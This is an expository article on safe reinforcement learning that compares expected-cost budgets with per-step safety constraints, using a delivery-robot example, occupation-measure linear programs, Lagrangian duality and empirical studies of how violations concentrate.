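# Expected-cost budgets and per-step safety constraints in reinforcement learning

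## Costs, policies and the two kinds of safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some kind of harm within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, driving, medical care and the fine-tuning of large language models among the field's applications. A designer can state the limit in two main ways. An expected-cost budget caps the average total harm per episode. A per-step constraint sets a condition that must hold at every time step. In general, each allows harms that the other rules out, so a per-step constraint is not simply a stricter budget.

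### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot at a depot can take a parcel by a short route or a long one. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has a 2% chance of a fall, which ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1. The long route earns a reward of 6 and has no risk of a fall. This problem can be solved by hand and includes all the parts of the general theory.

That theory rests on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions taken one after another under uncertainty. At each time step t the process is in a state sₜ, which describes everything that affects what happens next. The robot has three possible states: at the depot, delivered, and fallen. The agent picks an action aₜ, here one of the two routes. It then receives a number, the reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the process moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, not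 on earlier ones, which is why the process is called "Markov". An episode is one complete run from the starting state to the end, which here is a delivery, a fall or a time limit. Some problems have no natural end, and their episodes run for ever.

A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. It can be deterministic or random. Since the robot makes one decision per episode, its policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the short route. The robot always takes the short route if p = 1, never if p = 0, and on about three runs in ten if p = 0.3.

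Longer episodes produce many rewards, and the usual way to add them up gives later ones less weight. A reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 at step 10 and 0.37 at step 100. Discounting also keeps the total finite when an episode never ends. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The robot's episodes are short enough to use γ = 1, which means no discounting. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot gets the reward of 10 for choosing the short route, whether or not it falls.

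The same policy can produce very different episodes, because the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses all involve chance. The expectation, written E, is the average total over all possible episodes, with each episode's total weighted by its probability. An actual episode may not look like the average, just as no throw of a die shows 3.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward.

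In probability theory, an event happens almost surely if it has probability 1. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, this means the event happens in every outcome with nonzero probability. The "almost" is needed when there are infinitely many. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, but the probability of that is 0, so tails almost surely comes up at least once.

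### Cost as a second signal

Reward measures how well the task is going. Harm is measured separately by the cost c(s, a), a non-negative number assigned to taking action a in state s. The cost may be a flag, 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or a graded measure of damage or of some resource consumed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) allows for all of these. For the robot, c is 1 in the fallen state and 0 in the others. Because costs are never negative, no step can reduce an episode's total cost.

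A designer could do without the second signal and simply subtract something from the reward for each fall. The trouble is deciding how much. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that earns reward by driving fast and thereby raises its chance of a collision. To settle that trade-off with a penalty, the designer has to know beforehand how much speed a collision is worth, and the number of collisions is then whatever the chosen price happens to produce. With a separate cost, the designer states the tolerable amount of harm directly. (The price does not vanish. It comes back as the Lagrange multiplier λ, which many algorithms adjust until the limit holds.)

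A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more such costs and a limit on each. It can have separate costs for falls and battery drain, for example, with no need to convert one into the other.

### The two limits

The expected-cost budget is the condition

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

In words: take the cost at each step, discount it, add up the whole episode, and average over all the ways an episode can go; the result must be no more than d. The per-step constraint is

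c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w at every t, with probability 1

This formula means that the cost of each step must be no more than w in every episode that has any real chance of happening. Zhao and colleagues define both problems, using d and w for the limits. Separate letters are worth keeping because d applies to the cost of a whole episode and w to the cost of a single step. Kushwaha and colleagues write d for both, which makes the second formula look like the first with the sum and the average removed.

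In a sense it is, and the two deletions are independent of each other. A designer can drop the average and keep the sum, or keep the average and drop the sum. Wachi and colleagues, who catalogue seven constraint formulas in all, include both of these mixed cases:

| | Limit on the discounted total | Limit on each single step |
|---|---|---|
| On average over episodes | expected-cost budget | average cost at each step |
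| With probability 1 | total cost of every episode | per-step constraint |

A separate body of research covers the lower left cell. The upper right cell is easy to misread, because a limit on the average cost at step 5 still allows a very large cost at that step in a few episodes.

Wachi and colleagues require each step to be safe with probability 1, which is equivalent to requiring, with probability 1, a whole episode without a violation. If the chance of a violation is 0 at each step, it is also 0 for all the steps together, even when there are infinitely many. With a per-step probability below 1, a safe episode can be much less likely than a safe step. For example, if each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, an episode of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of passing without a violation.

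Which of the two limits is stricter depends on w, γ and the budget. If w is 0, an agent that satisfies the per-step constraint never incurs any cost, so it meets every budget. If w is above 0, small costs can add up. With w = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a policy can satisfy the constraint at every step and still reach a discounted total cost of 10. A budget of 5 would rule out that policy, but it would allow steps with costs far above 0.1 if they were rare enough.

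Many per-step constraints are first stated as physical conditions, without a cost function. Kushwaha and colleagues give three examples. A robot arm's motor torque must stay under a maximum, because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware; a car must keep a required distance from the nearest obstacle; and a drone must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude. Zhao and colleagues add a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. Conditions on the state, like the car's distance or the drone's altitude, can be put into the formula using a safety margin m(s), a function that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the car, m(s) is the distance to the obstacle minus the required distance. If the cost is 1 when m(s) is negative and otherwise 0, and w = 0, the per-step constraint becomes m(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step. The torque limit doesn't need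 a margin function, because the cost is the size of the torque and w is the maximum.

### Where the limits come from

The expected-cost budget comes from operations research, the mathematics of running queues, warehouses and fleets. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (Derman and Klein, 1965) observed that linear programming can handle many side constraints on a Markov decision problem, while dynamic programming, the usual method, has difficulty with them. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) takes a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for the study of MDPs with additional constraints. The standard reference today is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, says the book considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. One chapter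 works through the control of a single queue.

Per-step constraints have two origins. One is control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published a paper on when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. His condition applies only at the edge of the set, where the motion must not point outwards at any point. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides the paper in English. Mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and engineers did so again in the 2000s, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019).

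The other source is formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a property a safety property if it "states that something will not happen". In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below 0 or rises above b. Lamport proves it by showing that it holds at the start and that no single step can make it false. Ames and colleagues connect the two lines of work by defining a system as safe with respect to a set if, having started inside the set, it never leaves.

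Altman's subject and Lamport's example both involve a queue of limited size, but they differ in whether overflow is acceptable. The manager of a communications network accepts some lost messages as normal, and tries to keep the average loss low while weighing it against speed. In Lamport's program, writing even one message into a full buffer means that the program is wrong.

Control theorists still use safety in Lamport's sense, that something bad never happens. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a constraint set, the states in which the system must always remain. Its running example is a model vehicle on a race track that must stay between the boundaries and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second. A vehicle can satisfy both limits now and still be going too fast for the next bend, so the theory also needs the feasible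 set, the states from which some policy can keep the system within the constraint set from then on.

### Three unreliable words

Researchers call per-step constraints "state-wise", "instantaneous" or "hard". Zhao and colleagues, like many others, use the three words almost interchangeably, but each word also has at least one other meaning.

"Hard" is the most misleading term. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns over many episodes under a limit on an expected total, and it counts violations in two ways. Let d be the cost budget and Cₖ the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. The "soft" count adds up Cₖ − d over all episodes and reports the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so episodes under budget offset episodes over it. The "hard" count adds up only the overshoots.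 If the expected cost alternates between 0.1 over budget and 0.1 under for 100 episodes, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 5. The hard count is stricter, but Cₖ is still an average over the ways episode k can go, so the count does not show whether any single step is safe. Zhou and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

Other papers define "hard" and "soft" differently. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) lists three settings that are all usually called "hard", in which the sum of the overshoots grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the sum stays below a constant, or the constraints hold in every episode. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an expected-cost budget above zero "soft" however the violations are added up, because such a budget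 permits visits to very costly states if they are unlikely enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) uses "hard" in both senses, for "instantaneous hard constraints" that apply at each step and for a "hard" violation that is measured without cancellation.

"Instantaneous" is better, though it covers both cells in the right-hand column of the table above. Wachi and colleagues have an "expected instantaneous" constraint and an "almost surely instantaneous" one, and only the second is a per-step constraint. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) uses a strict definition, calling a state unsafe if every available action could lead to a next state that breaks the limit, however unlikely that is.

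*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses "state-wise" to describe a kind of budget. An ordinary budget averages over starting states too, so a policy can meet it while doing badly from some of them. The state-wise budget instead requires the expected discounted cost to be at most d from each starting state for which any policy can achieve that. In the paper's emergency-braking example, a car that starts too close and too fast will crash whatever it does, so the requirement excludes such states. From any one starting state, the limit is still on an average total, so a policy can satisfy it even if a rare episode has a very high cost.

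The plainer term "per-step constraint" has none of this history. It refers only to the second formula, which limits the cost of every step with probability 1.

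## What a budget on expected cost permits

Very different patterns of harm can have the same expected cost, and a budget on expected cost permits either all of them or none. This is because expected cost averages over random outcomes, the steps of an episode, starting states and time.

### Chance

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.01. A fall has a cost of 1 and happens on 2% of short-route trips, so a robot that takes the short route with probability p has an expected cost of 0.02p, which is within the budget if p is at most 0.5. The expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, which rises with p, so the best policy within the budget takes the short route with probability 0.5. (Larger problems need the methods of the next section, but their solutions can be random mixtures of the same kind.) The robot's expected reward is then 8, and it falls once in 100 deliveries on average. A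 per-step constraint with w = 0 would rule out the short route and reduce the expected reward to 6.

"Once in 100" is itself an average. In a run of 100 deliveries, the chance of no fall is 37%, the chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The policy does not adjust to past falls, so every delivery carries the same 1% risk.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so it complies with a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They found similar patterns in trained agents. Many learning algorithms raise a penalty on cost when the measured average exceeds d, and as Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same average produce the same correction, however their costs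 are spread across episodes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds that an algorithm using a penalty on expected cost cannot properly assign blame for a violation, because the expectation mixes all the episodes together.

Researchers often call a policy "safe" when it satisfies only this kind of limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that maintains safety throughout learning, meaning that the policy used in each training episode has an expected total cost of at most d, averaged over the starting state and random disturbances. This is stricter than what many methods achieve, since they meet the budget only after training, but a single episode can still go far over it.

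### The steps of an episode

The budget limits the expected total cost of an episode, so one large cost can take the place of many small ones. Suppose the robot makes longer trips, with no discounting. A scrape against a wall has a cost of 1, a fall has a cost of 100, and the budget is 25. A policy that scrapes the wall 25 times in every episode has an expected cost of 25. So does a policy that never scrapes it but falls in one episode out of four. By choosing these costs, the designer has made a fall exactly as bad as 100 scrapes, perhaps without meaning to.

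Even in an episode with no randomness, a budget on expected cost treats one collision that costs 25 the same as 25 scrapes that cost 1 each. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a cumulative limit is not enough in many applications because the largest single cost has to stay below a threshold. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a policy can meet its budget and still take an isolated unsafe action.

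Some benchmarks don't measure how severe a violation is. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, the cost of each step is the number of safety rules the agent is breaking, and the budget is 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Each rule counts only as broken or not broken, so a slight breach adds as much to the cost as a serious one.

### Starting situations

The budget also applies to an average over starting states. If two starting states are equally likely, and a policy never breaks a limit from one but breaks it 10% of the time from the other, its overall violation rate is 5%. For a language model, the starting state is the user's prompt.

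Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, show why an optimiser might choose such a policy. Their example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and three possible plans:

| Plan | Reward | Violation rate in A | Violation rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer the decision | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

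If the average violation rate must be at most 5%, the best policy is to use the cautious plan in both situations. It earns 0.80, and all of its violations occur in B, where each added point of risk brings the most reward. Switching from deferral to the cautious plan in B adds 0.5 to the reward for 10 percentage points of risk, while switching from the cautious plan to the risky one in A adds only 0.2 for 60 points. If A and B were two groups of patients, group B would bear all the harm.

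If the 5% limit applied to each situation separately, the agent would have to defer half the time in B, and the average reward would drop to 0.675. If every plan the agent might choose had to meet the limit, the agent could not use the cautious plan in B, and the reward would be 0.55. Ma and colleagues proposed a budget for each starting state, which also avoids averaging over situations.

### A test with five scenarios

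Bagci and colleagues then measured the effect in trained agents. Their agents planned missions in a wargame simulator, making one decision per mission, and could choose to stand down. A mission counted as a violation if it broke any of three limits, including a minimum fuel reserve. The missions came in equal numbers from five scenarios. The researchers ran each of seven learning algorithms three times, with 8,000 training missions per run, and tested every resulting policy on 200 new missions per scenario. Four of the algorithms had a target violation rate of at most 5%, averaged over the scenarios.

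One policy from these four algorithms broke a limit in 39 of its 1,000 test missions, or 3.9%, which is within the 5% budget. All 39 violations came from a single scenario, where the rate was 19.5%, almost four times the budget. Another policy, trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), had 34 violations, again all in one scenario. Its rate was 3.4% overall and 17% in that scenario.

In those tests the agent always used its most probable plan. But a budget on expected cost applies to plans drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, since the best policy may be a mixture of plans. With plans drawn this way, seven of the 12 average-based policies had an overall rate of 5% or less, but four of those seven were above 5% in at least one scenario.

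A single average also depends on how often each scenario occurs. The policy with 39 violations has a rate of 3.9% when its bad scenario makes up a fifth of the missions. If that share rose to half, the rate would be almost 10%, even if the policy stayed the same.

The paper's own algorithm allows only plans that a learned risk model rates as safe enough in the current situation. It stayed within 5% in every scenario in all three runs. Its average reward was 0.574, against 0.581 for the best of the average-based algorithms, so the stricter limit reduced reward only slightly in this test.

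This evidence comes from only one simulator, with three training runs per algorithm, and half of the average-based runs had not reached their budget when training ended. The two algorithms that produced the lopsided policies each had another run that stayed within 5% in every scenario. A budget on the average therefore allows violations to concentrate in one scenario, but they don't always do so. Each episode contained only one decision, so the study doesn't show how costs build up over many steps.

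### Time

Discounting makes later harm count less against the budget. With γ = 0.99, a disaster that costs 1 and is certain to happen at step 459 has a discounted cost of 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 0.0099, which fits within a budget of 0.01. A robot that chooses ten actions a second reaches that step after 46 seconds. The same budget allows the disaster with a probability of at most 1% at step 0, 2.7% at step 100, and 20% at step 300.

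*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives an exact interpretation of expected discounted cost for a disaster that can happen only once and costs 1. The expected discounted cost is a weighted average of the probabilities that the disaster has happened by step 0, by step 1, by step 2 and so on, with weight (1 − γ)γʰ on step h. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight, and everything from step 459 onwards carries less than 1%. Equivalently, if the episode stopped with probability 1% after every step, the discounted cost would be the probability that the disaster happens before the stop.

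A designer can avoid this by leaving costs undiscounted, which works whenever episodes end. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) defines its constraint this way, summing costs without discounting until the episode ends. Wachi and colleagues use separate discount factors for cost and reward. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested learn from discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted ones, so the quantity the algorithm controls is not quite the one the researchers report.

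For processes that never end, some researchers limit the long-run average cost per step, as in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025). This counts early and late steps equally. But a one-time disaster with cost K adds only K/N to the average over N steps, which shrinks to zero as N grows, however large K is. The limit therefore constrains only harms that recur or keep incurring costs.

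### Can an agent spend its budget on one disaster?

These averages suggest a blunter objection to budgets, which is that an agent can spend the whole amount on a single disaster. The argument has three premises:

1. The disaster has a finite cost K, in the same unit as the other harms that the budget covers.
2. The probability of the disaster times K, plus the expected cost of everything else, is no more than d.
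3. The agent maximises reward, and uses any slack in the budget when that pays.

Costs are normally finite. An infinite cost would turn the budget into a ban, because any chance of the disaster, however small, would make the expected cost infinite, and a learning algorithm could not compute with it. Wachi and colleagues assume that every cost lies between 0 and 1. A disaster's cost can also be too low if the disaster ends the episode and so prevents further costs. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, a robot that would otherwise scrape the wall 50 more times reduces its total cost by falling at once.

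If K is no more than d, the disaster can happen in every episode. If K is larger, it can happen in a fraction d/K of episodes, provided nothing else uses the budget. The agent can take a dangerous action rarely, so it doesn't need to find one with exactly the right level of risk. For example, the robot takes a route with a 2% risk on half its trips, which gives it an average risk of 1%. If the designer allowed only deterministic policies, the robot would have to take the long route every time and would earn 6 instead of 8, no more than it would with a budget of zero.

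Using slack in the budget is worthwhile only if the dangerous action earns more reward on average, after subtracting any reward lost in the disaster. The robot's short route meets this condition. Even if a fall forfeited the entire reward for that delivery, the short route would earn 9.8 on average, compared with 6 for the long one. If the reward for the short route were 6.1 and a fall forfeited it, the average would be just under 6, and the best policy would leave the budget unused.

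Real learners also fall short of the ideal maximiser in the premise. Two of the average-based algorithms that Bagci and colleagues tested broke limits in only 0.4% of missions when they used their most probable plans, although the budget was 5%. They held back in 27% and 47% of missions and earned less than they could have. Bagci and colleagues suspect that early violations drive such learners back to the safe option before they find a plan that is both useful and safe enough.

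The objection is correct about what a budget permits and about what the best policy does when dangerous behavior earns more reward. It doesn't show that a trained agent will cause the disaster, and the designer can still assign the disaster a different cost.

### Raising the price

Let P be the probability that an episode includes the disaster. Without discounting, each such episode costs at least K, and no episode costs less than 0, so the average cost is at least P × K. If the budget holds, then P × K ≤ d, and therefore

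P ≤ d/K

This is a case of Markov's inequality, and it holds for any policy and environment. If a fall has a cost of 100 and the budget is 25, falls can happen in at most a quarter of episodes. If the designer raises the cost to 25,000, the limit becomes one episode in a thousand. For the delivery robot with its budget of 0.01, a cost of one million per fall would allow the short route only once in two million trips, which few designers would care to distinguish from a ban.

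Discounting weakens the guarantee, because a disaster at step t adds only γᵗK to the discounted cost. For episodes that can last until step T, the bound becomes d/(γᵀK). With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the designer must set K about 23,000 times higher to get the same protection.

The bound can also be too strict. Wachi and colleagues prove a version in which the cost counts visits to unsafe states, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. If the agent spends ten steps on average in the unsafe region once it gets there, the expected count is ten times the probability, and the budget rejects policies that a direct limit on the probability would accept. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the two constraints as different problems. They are not equivalent, although a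 well-chosen cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of a collision.

The more serious difficulty is learning when the disaster's cost is in the millions. Take K = 1,000,000 and d = 1, so that the disaster may happen in at most one episode in a million. Suppose a policy is exactly at this limit and the algorithm estimates its cost from batches of 1,000 episodes. About 999 batches in 1,000 contain no disaster, so their estimated cost is 0. In the remaining batch, the estimate is 1,000, a thousand times the budget. The estimates average out to the true value of 1, but none is close to it. An algorithm that adjusts a penalty after each batch therefore gets cost estimates of 0 for a very long time and then makes an enormous correction.

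Collecting more data helps only slowly. Mestres and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an algorithm that estimates costs from sample episodes, but the number of episodes the guarantee requires for each update grows with the square of the largest possible cost estimate. If assigning a higher cost to a disaster raises that maximum from 100 to one million, the requirement grows by a factor of 100 million. That many episodes are enough even in the worst case, and rare disasters can need fewer. But even a simple check takes many trials. Bagci and colleagues note that showing with 95% confidence that a plan's violation rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 trials without a violation. For a rate of one in a million, the same calculation gives about three million trials.

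Changing the units makes no difference, because only the ratio of the budget d to the disaster's cost K matters. Setting the cost to 1 and the budget to 0.000001 leaves the problem unchanged. A designer who already knows which action causes the disaster can forbid that action, so the agent never needs to experience the disaster.

### Separate budgets and true totals

Assigning a very high cost to one harm can leave the agent free to cause lesser harms often. If a fall costs 1,000,000, a scrape costs 1 and the budget d is 25, the agent can scrape the wall an average of 25 times per episode. To reduce that to five, the designer would have to raise the cost of a scrape to 5 or lower d to 5, which would also make the limit on falls five times stricter.

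The remedy is to give each harm its own budget. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) studies agents that incur several costs at each step and have a separate threshold for each average cost. It measures lost reward and the amount by which each cost exceeds its threshold as separate numbers. For the robot, the designer could allow 0.01 falls and five scrapes per episode on average, so that reducing scrapes would not permit more falls. If a fall has a cost of 1, can happen only once per episode and is not discounted, its budget is the highest acceptable probability of a fall per episode.

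With a separate budget for each harm, an agent can no longer offset more of one harm with less of another, but each budget still averages over chance and over starting situations. A fall budget of 0.01 still allows the robot to take the short route half the time. The designer also has to know in advance which harms need their own budgets.

For some harms, such as energy use, mechanical wear, emissions and drug dose, the total is the right measure. Chow and colleagues argue that in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance it is "more natural to define safety over the whole trajectory" than over single states and actions. Suppose a drone has 100 units of energy for a flight of 1,000 steps. A per-step limit of 0.1 keeps the total within 100, but it forbids a take-off that needs 1 unit per step for a few seconds. A per-step limit of 1 allows the take-off but also allows a total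 of 1,000. No fixed per-step limit can therefore replace a limit on the sum. The sum should not be discounted, because a unit of energy used at step 900 drains the battery as much as one used at step 0.

Chow and colleagues also mention a robot that must avoid permanently damaging its hardware. That harm fits their definition of safety less well, because careful behaviour in other episodes does not repair the robot.

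Averaging over chance is reasonable when the harm from different episodes adds up to a single total, and that total is what matters. A company whose vehicles make 10,000 trips a year cares about its total emissions, and a trip that emits more than expected is offset by one that emits less. Drug doses don't offset each other across patients. If one patient receives twice the safe amount and another receives none, the average dose is within the limit, but the first patient has been poisoned. It is still right to sum each patient's doses over time, but the limit has to hold for every patient.

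## Finding the best policy within an expected-cost budget

Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so any method that estimates or improves one can do the same for the other. For example, many learning algorithms include a critic, a function that learns to predict the total future reward from a given state. The same code can train a second critic on the same episodes to predict the total future cost.

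### A linear program over visits

When the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the best policy exactly. The method describes a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the expected discounted number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. The full set of these numbers is the policy's occupation measure. (Some authors multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1.)

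The expected reward is then Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a), and the expected cost is Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a), where both sums run over all states and actions. Both are weighted sums of the ρ(s, a) values, which makes them much easier to optimise than formulas in the policy's own probabilities, because those formulas multiply probabilities together. For example, if a robot makes two risky choices in a row with probabilities p and q, the chance that it takes both risks is pq, and longer episodes produce longer products.

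Some sets of numbers don't correspond to any policy, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. Let μ(s′) be the probability that an episode starts in state s′. Then every state must satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

The left side counts visits to s′. The right side counts episodes that start there, plus arrivals from other states one step earlier. These equations are called flow constraints, since they also describe traffic through a junction. The whole problem is to maximise Σ r ρ subject to the flow constraints, ρ ≥ 0, and one extra row for the budget:

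Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) ≤ d

This is a linear program, and fast, reliable solvers for linear programs have existed for decades. A second kind of cost adds only one more constraint.

For the delivery robot, with γ = 1, let x and y be the expected numbers of short and long trips per episode, and z the expected number of falls. The flow constraints are x + y = 1 at the depot and z = 0.02x for the fallen state. The budget constraint is z ≤ 0.01. Maximising the expected reward, 10x + 6y, under these constraints gives x = y = 0.5 and a reward of 8, as before. Dividing each ρ(s, a) by the total for its state converts the solution into a policy, which here chooses each route with probability 0.5.

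The program has one variable for every pair of state and action. A grid of 10,000 cells with four actions has 40,000 variables, which is manageable. A robot with 20 joints, each with ten possible angles, has 10²⁰ states. That is too many for the program, and the robot's designer rarely knows the exact transition probabilities, so such problems require learning algorithms.

### How much randomness the best policy needs

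An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but with a budget the best policy may have to be random. In the linear program, the possible occupation measures form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) extends this result to very general state spaces. The expected reward is a weighted sum over the occupation measure, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and without a budget a deterministic policy is enough. The budget cuts through the solid and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge, and a point on an edge is a mixture of two deterministic policies. The robot's solid is a line from "always long" to "always short", and a budget of 0.01 cuts it in the middle.

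Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M budgets, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one budget, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, however many states there are. In the finite case, this follows because a corner solution of a linear program has at most as many nonzero variables as rows. There is one row per state and one per budget, and each state the agent visits needs at least one nonzero variable, which leaves at most M extra.

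The agent can also randomise just once, by drawing a deterministic policy before the episode begins and following it throughout. Piunovskiy and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, drawing from a set of at most M + 1 such policies is optimal. Their theorem covers undiscounted costs in tasks that can end, like the robot's.

In long episodes, the two kinds of randomness can distribute harm very differently. Suppose a robot passes the same junction 50 times per episode, and each risky turn there has a cost of 1. If it tosses a coin at every pass to decide whether to take the risky turn, it makes about 25 risky turns in each episode. If it tosses one coin at the start to decide for the whole episode, the expected cost is still 25, but it makes 50 risky turns in half of its episodes and none in the rest.

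### A price on cost

Most learning algorithms for larger problems replace the budget with a price. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise L by using r − λc as the reward.

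If the delivery robot takes the short route with probability p, its Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(0.02p − 0.01). The best p depends on the price:

| Price λ | Best policy at that price | Expected cost | Maximum of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always short | 0.02 | 10 |
| 100 | always short | 0.02 | 9 |
| 200 | every p ties | 0 to 0.02 | 8 |
| 300 | always long | 0 | 9 |

The last column is always at least as high as the best reward within the budget. This is because a policy that meets the budget has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least its reward. Each λ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the best reward within the budget, and finding the λ with the lowest bound is called the dual problem. For the robot, the lowest bound is 8, at λ = 200. The best reward within the budget is also 8, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero.

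The Lagrange multiplier also measures how much expected reward each extra unit of budget would add. Raising d by 0.001 lets the robot take the short route on another 5% of trips, which adds 0.2 to the expected reward, or 200 per unit of cost.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and the problem meets the Slater condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below d. The result isn't obvious, because the problem isn't convex in the policy's probabilities and non-convex problems often have a gap. The proof treats the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. Any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy, so a budget halfway between two others allows at least the average of their best rewards.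 This makes the function concave, so its graph never bends upwards. For the robot, the function is 6 + 200d up to d = 0.02 and then stays at 10. A concave graph lies on or below a straight line that touches it at the chosen budget, and the slope of that line is the penalty per unit of cost that closes the gap.

The Slater condition keeps the multiplier λ finite. The robot's problem meets this condition because the long route has a cost of 0, which is 0.01 below the budget. At the best λ, the maximum of L is 8, and "always long" has an L of 6 + 0.01λ, so λ can be at most 200. In general, λ is at most the reward lost by switching to the safe policy, divided by the room that policy leaves under the budget. This limit grows as the room shrinks, and a budget of zero leaves no room, so the bound then gives no limit on λ.

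These results cover all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that little is lost if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε, the total error in the normalised occupation measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Good network weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

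### When the right price gives the wrong policy

With a zero gap, the two problems have the same optimal value but can still have different solutions. At a penalty of 199 per unit of cost, the robot always takes the short route and incurs twice the permitted cost, while at 201 it always takes the long route and leaves the budget unused. At exactly 200, the 50:50 mixture ties with every other policy, so maximising r − 200c does not single it out.

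*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal. If the agent instead earns a weighted reward for time in each region, almost every choice of weights makes it spend all its time in one region or half its time at the base. When both regions have the same weight as the base, all policies earn the same reward.

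Their example concerns long-run averages, but the problem is common across CMDPs. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic solution. If the best policy within the budget has to be random, then at the right penalty weight some deterministic policy must score equally well on the penalised objective, as in the robot example.

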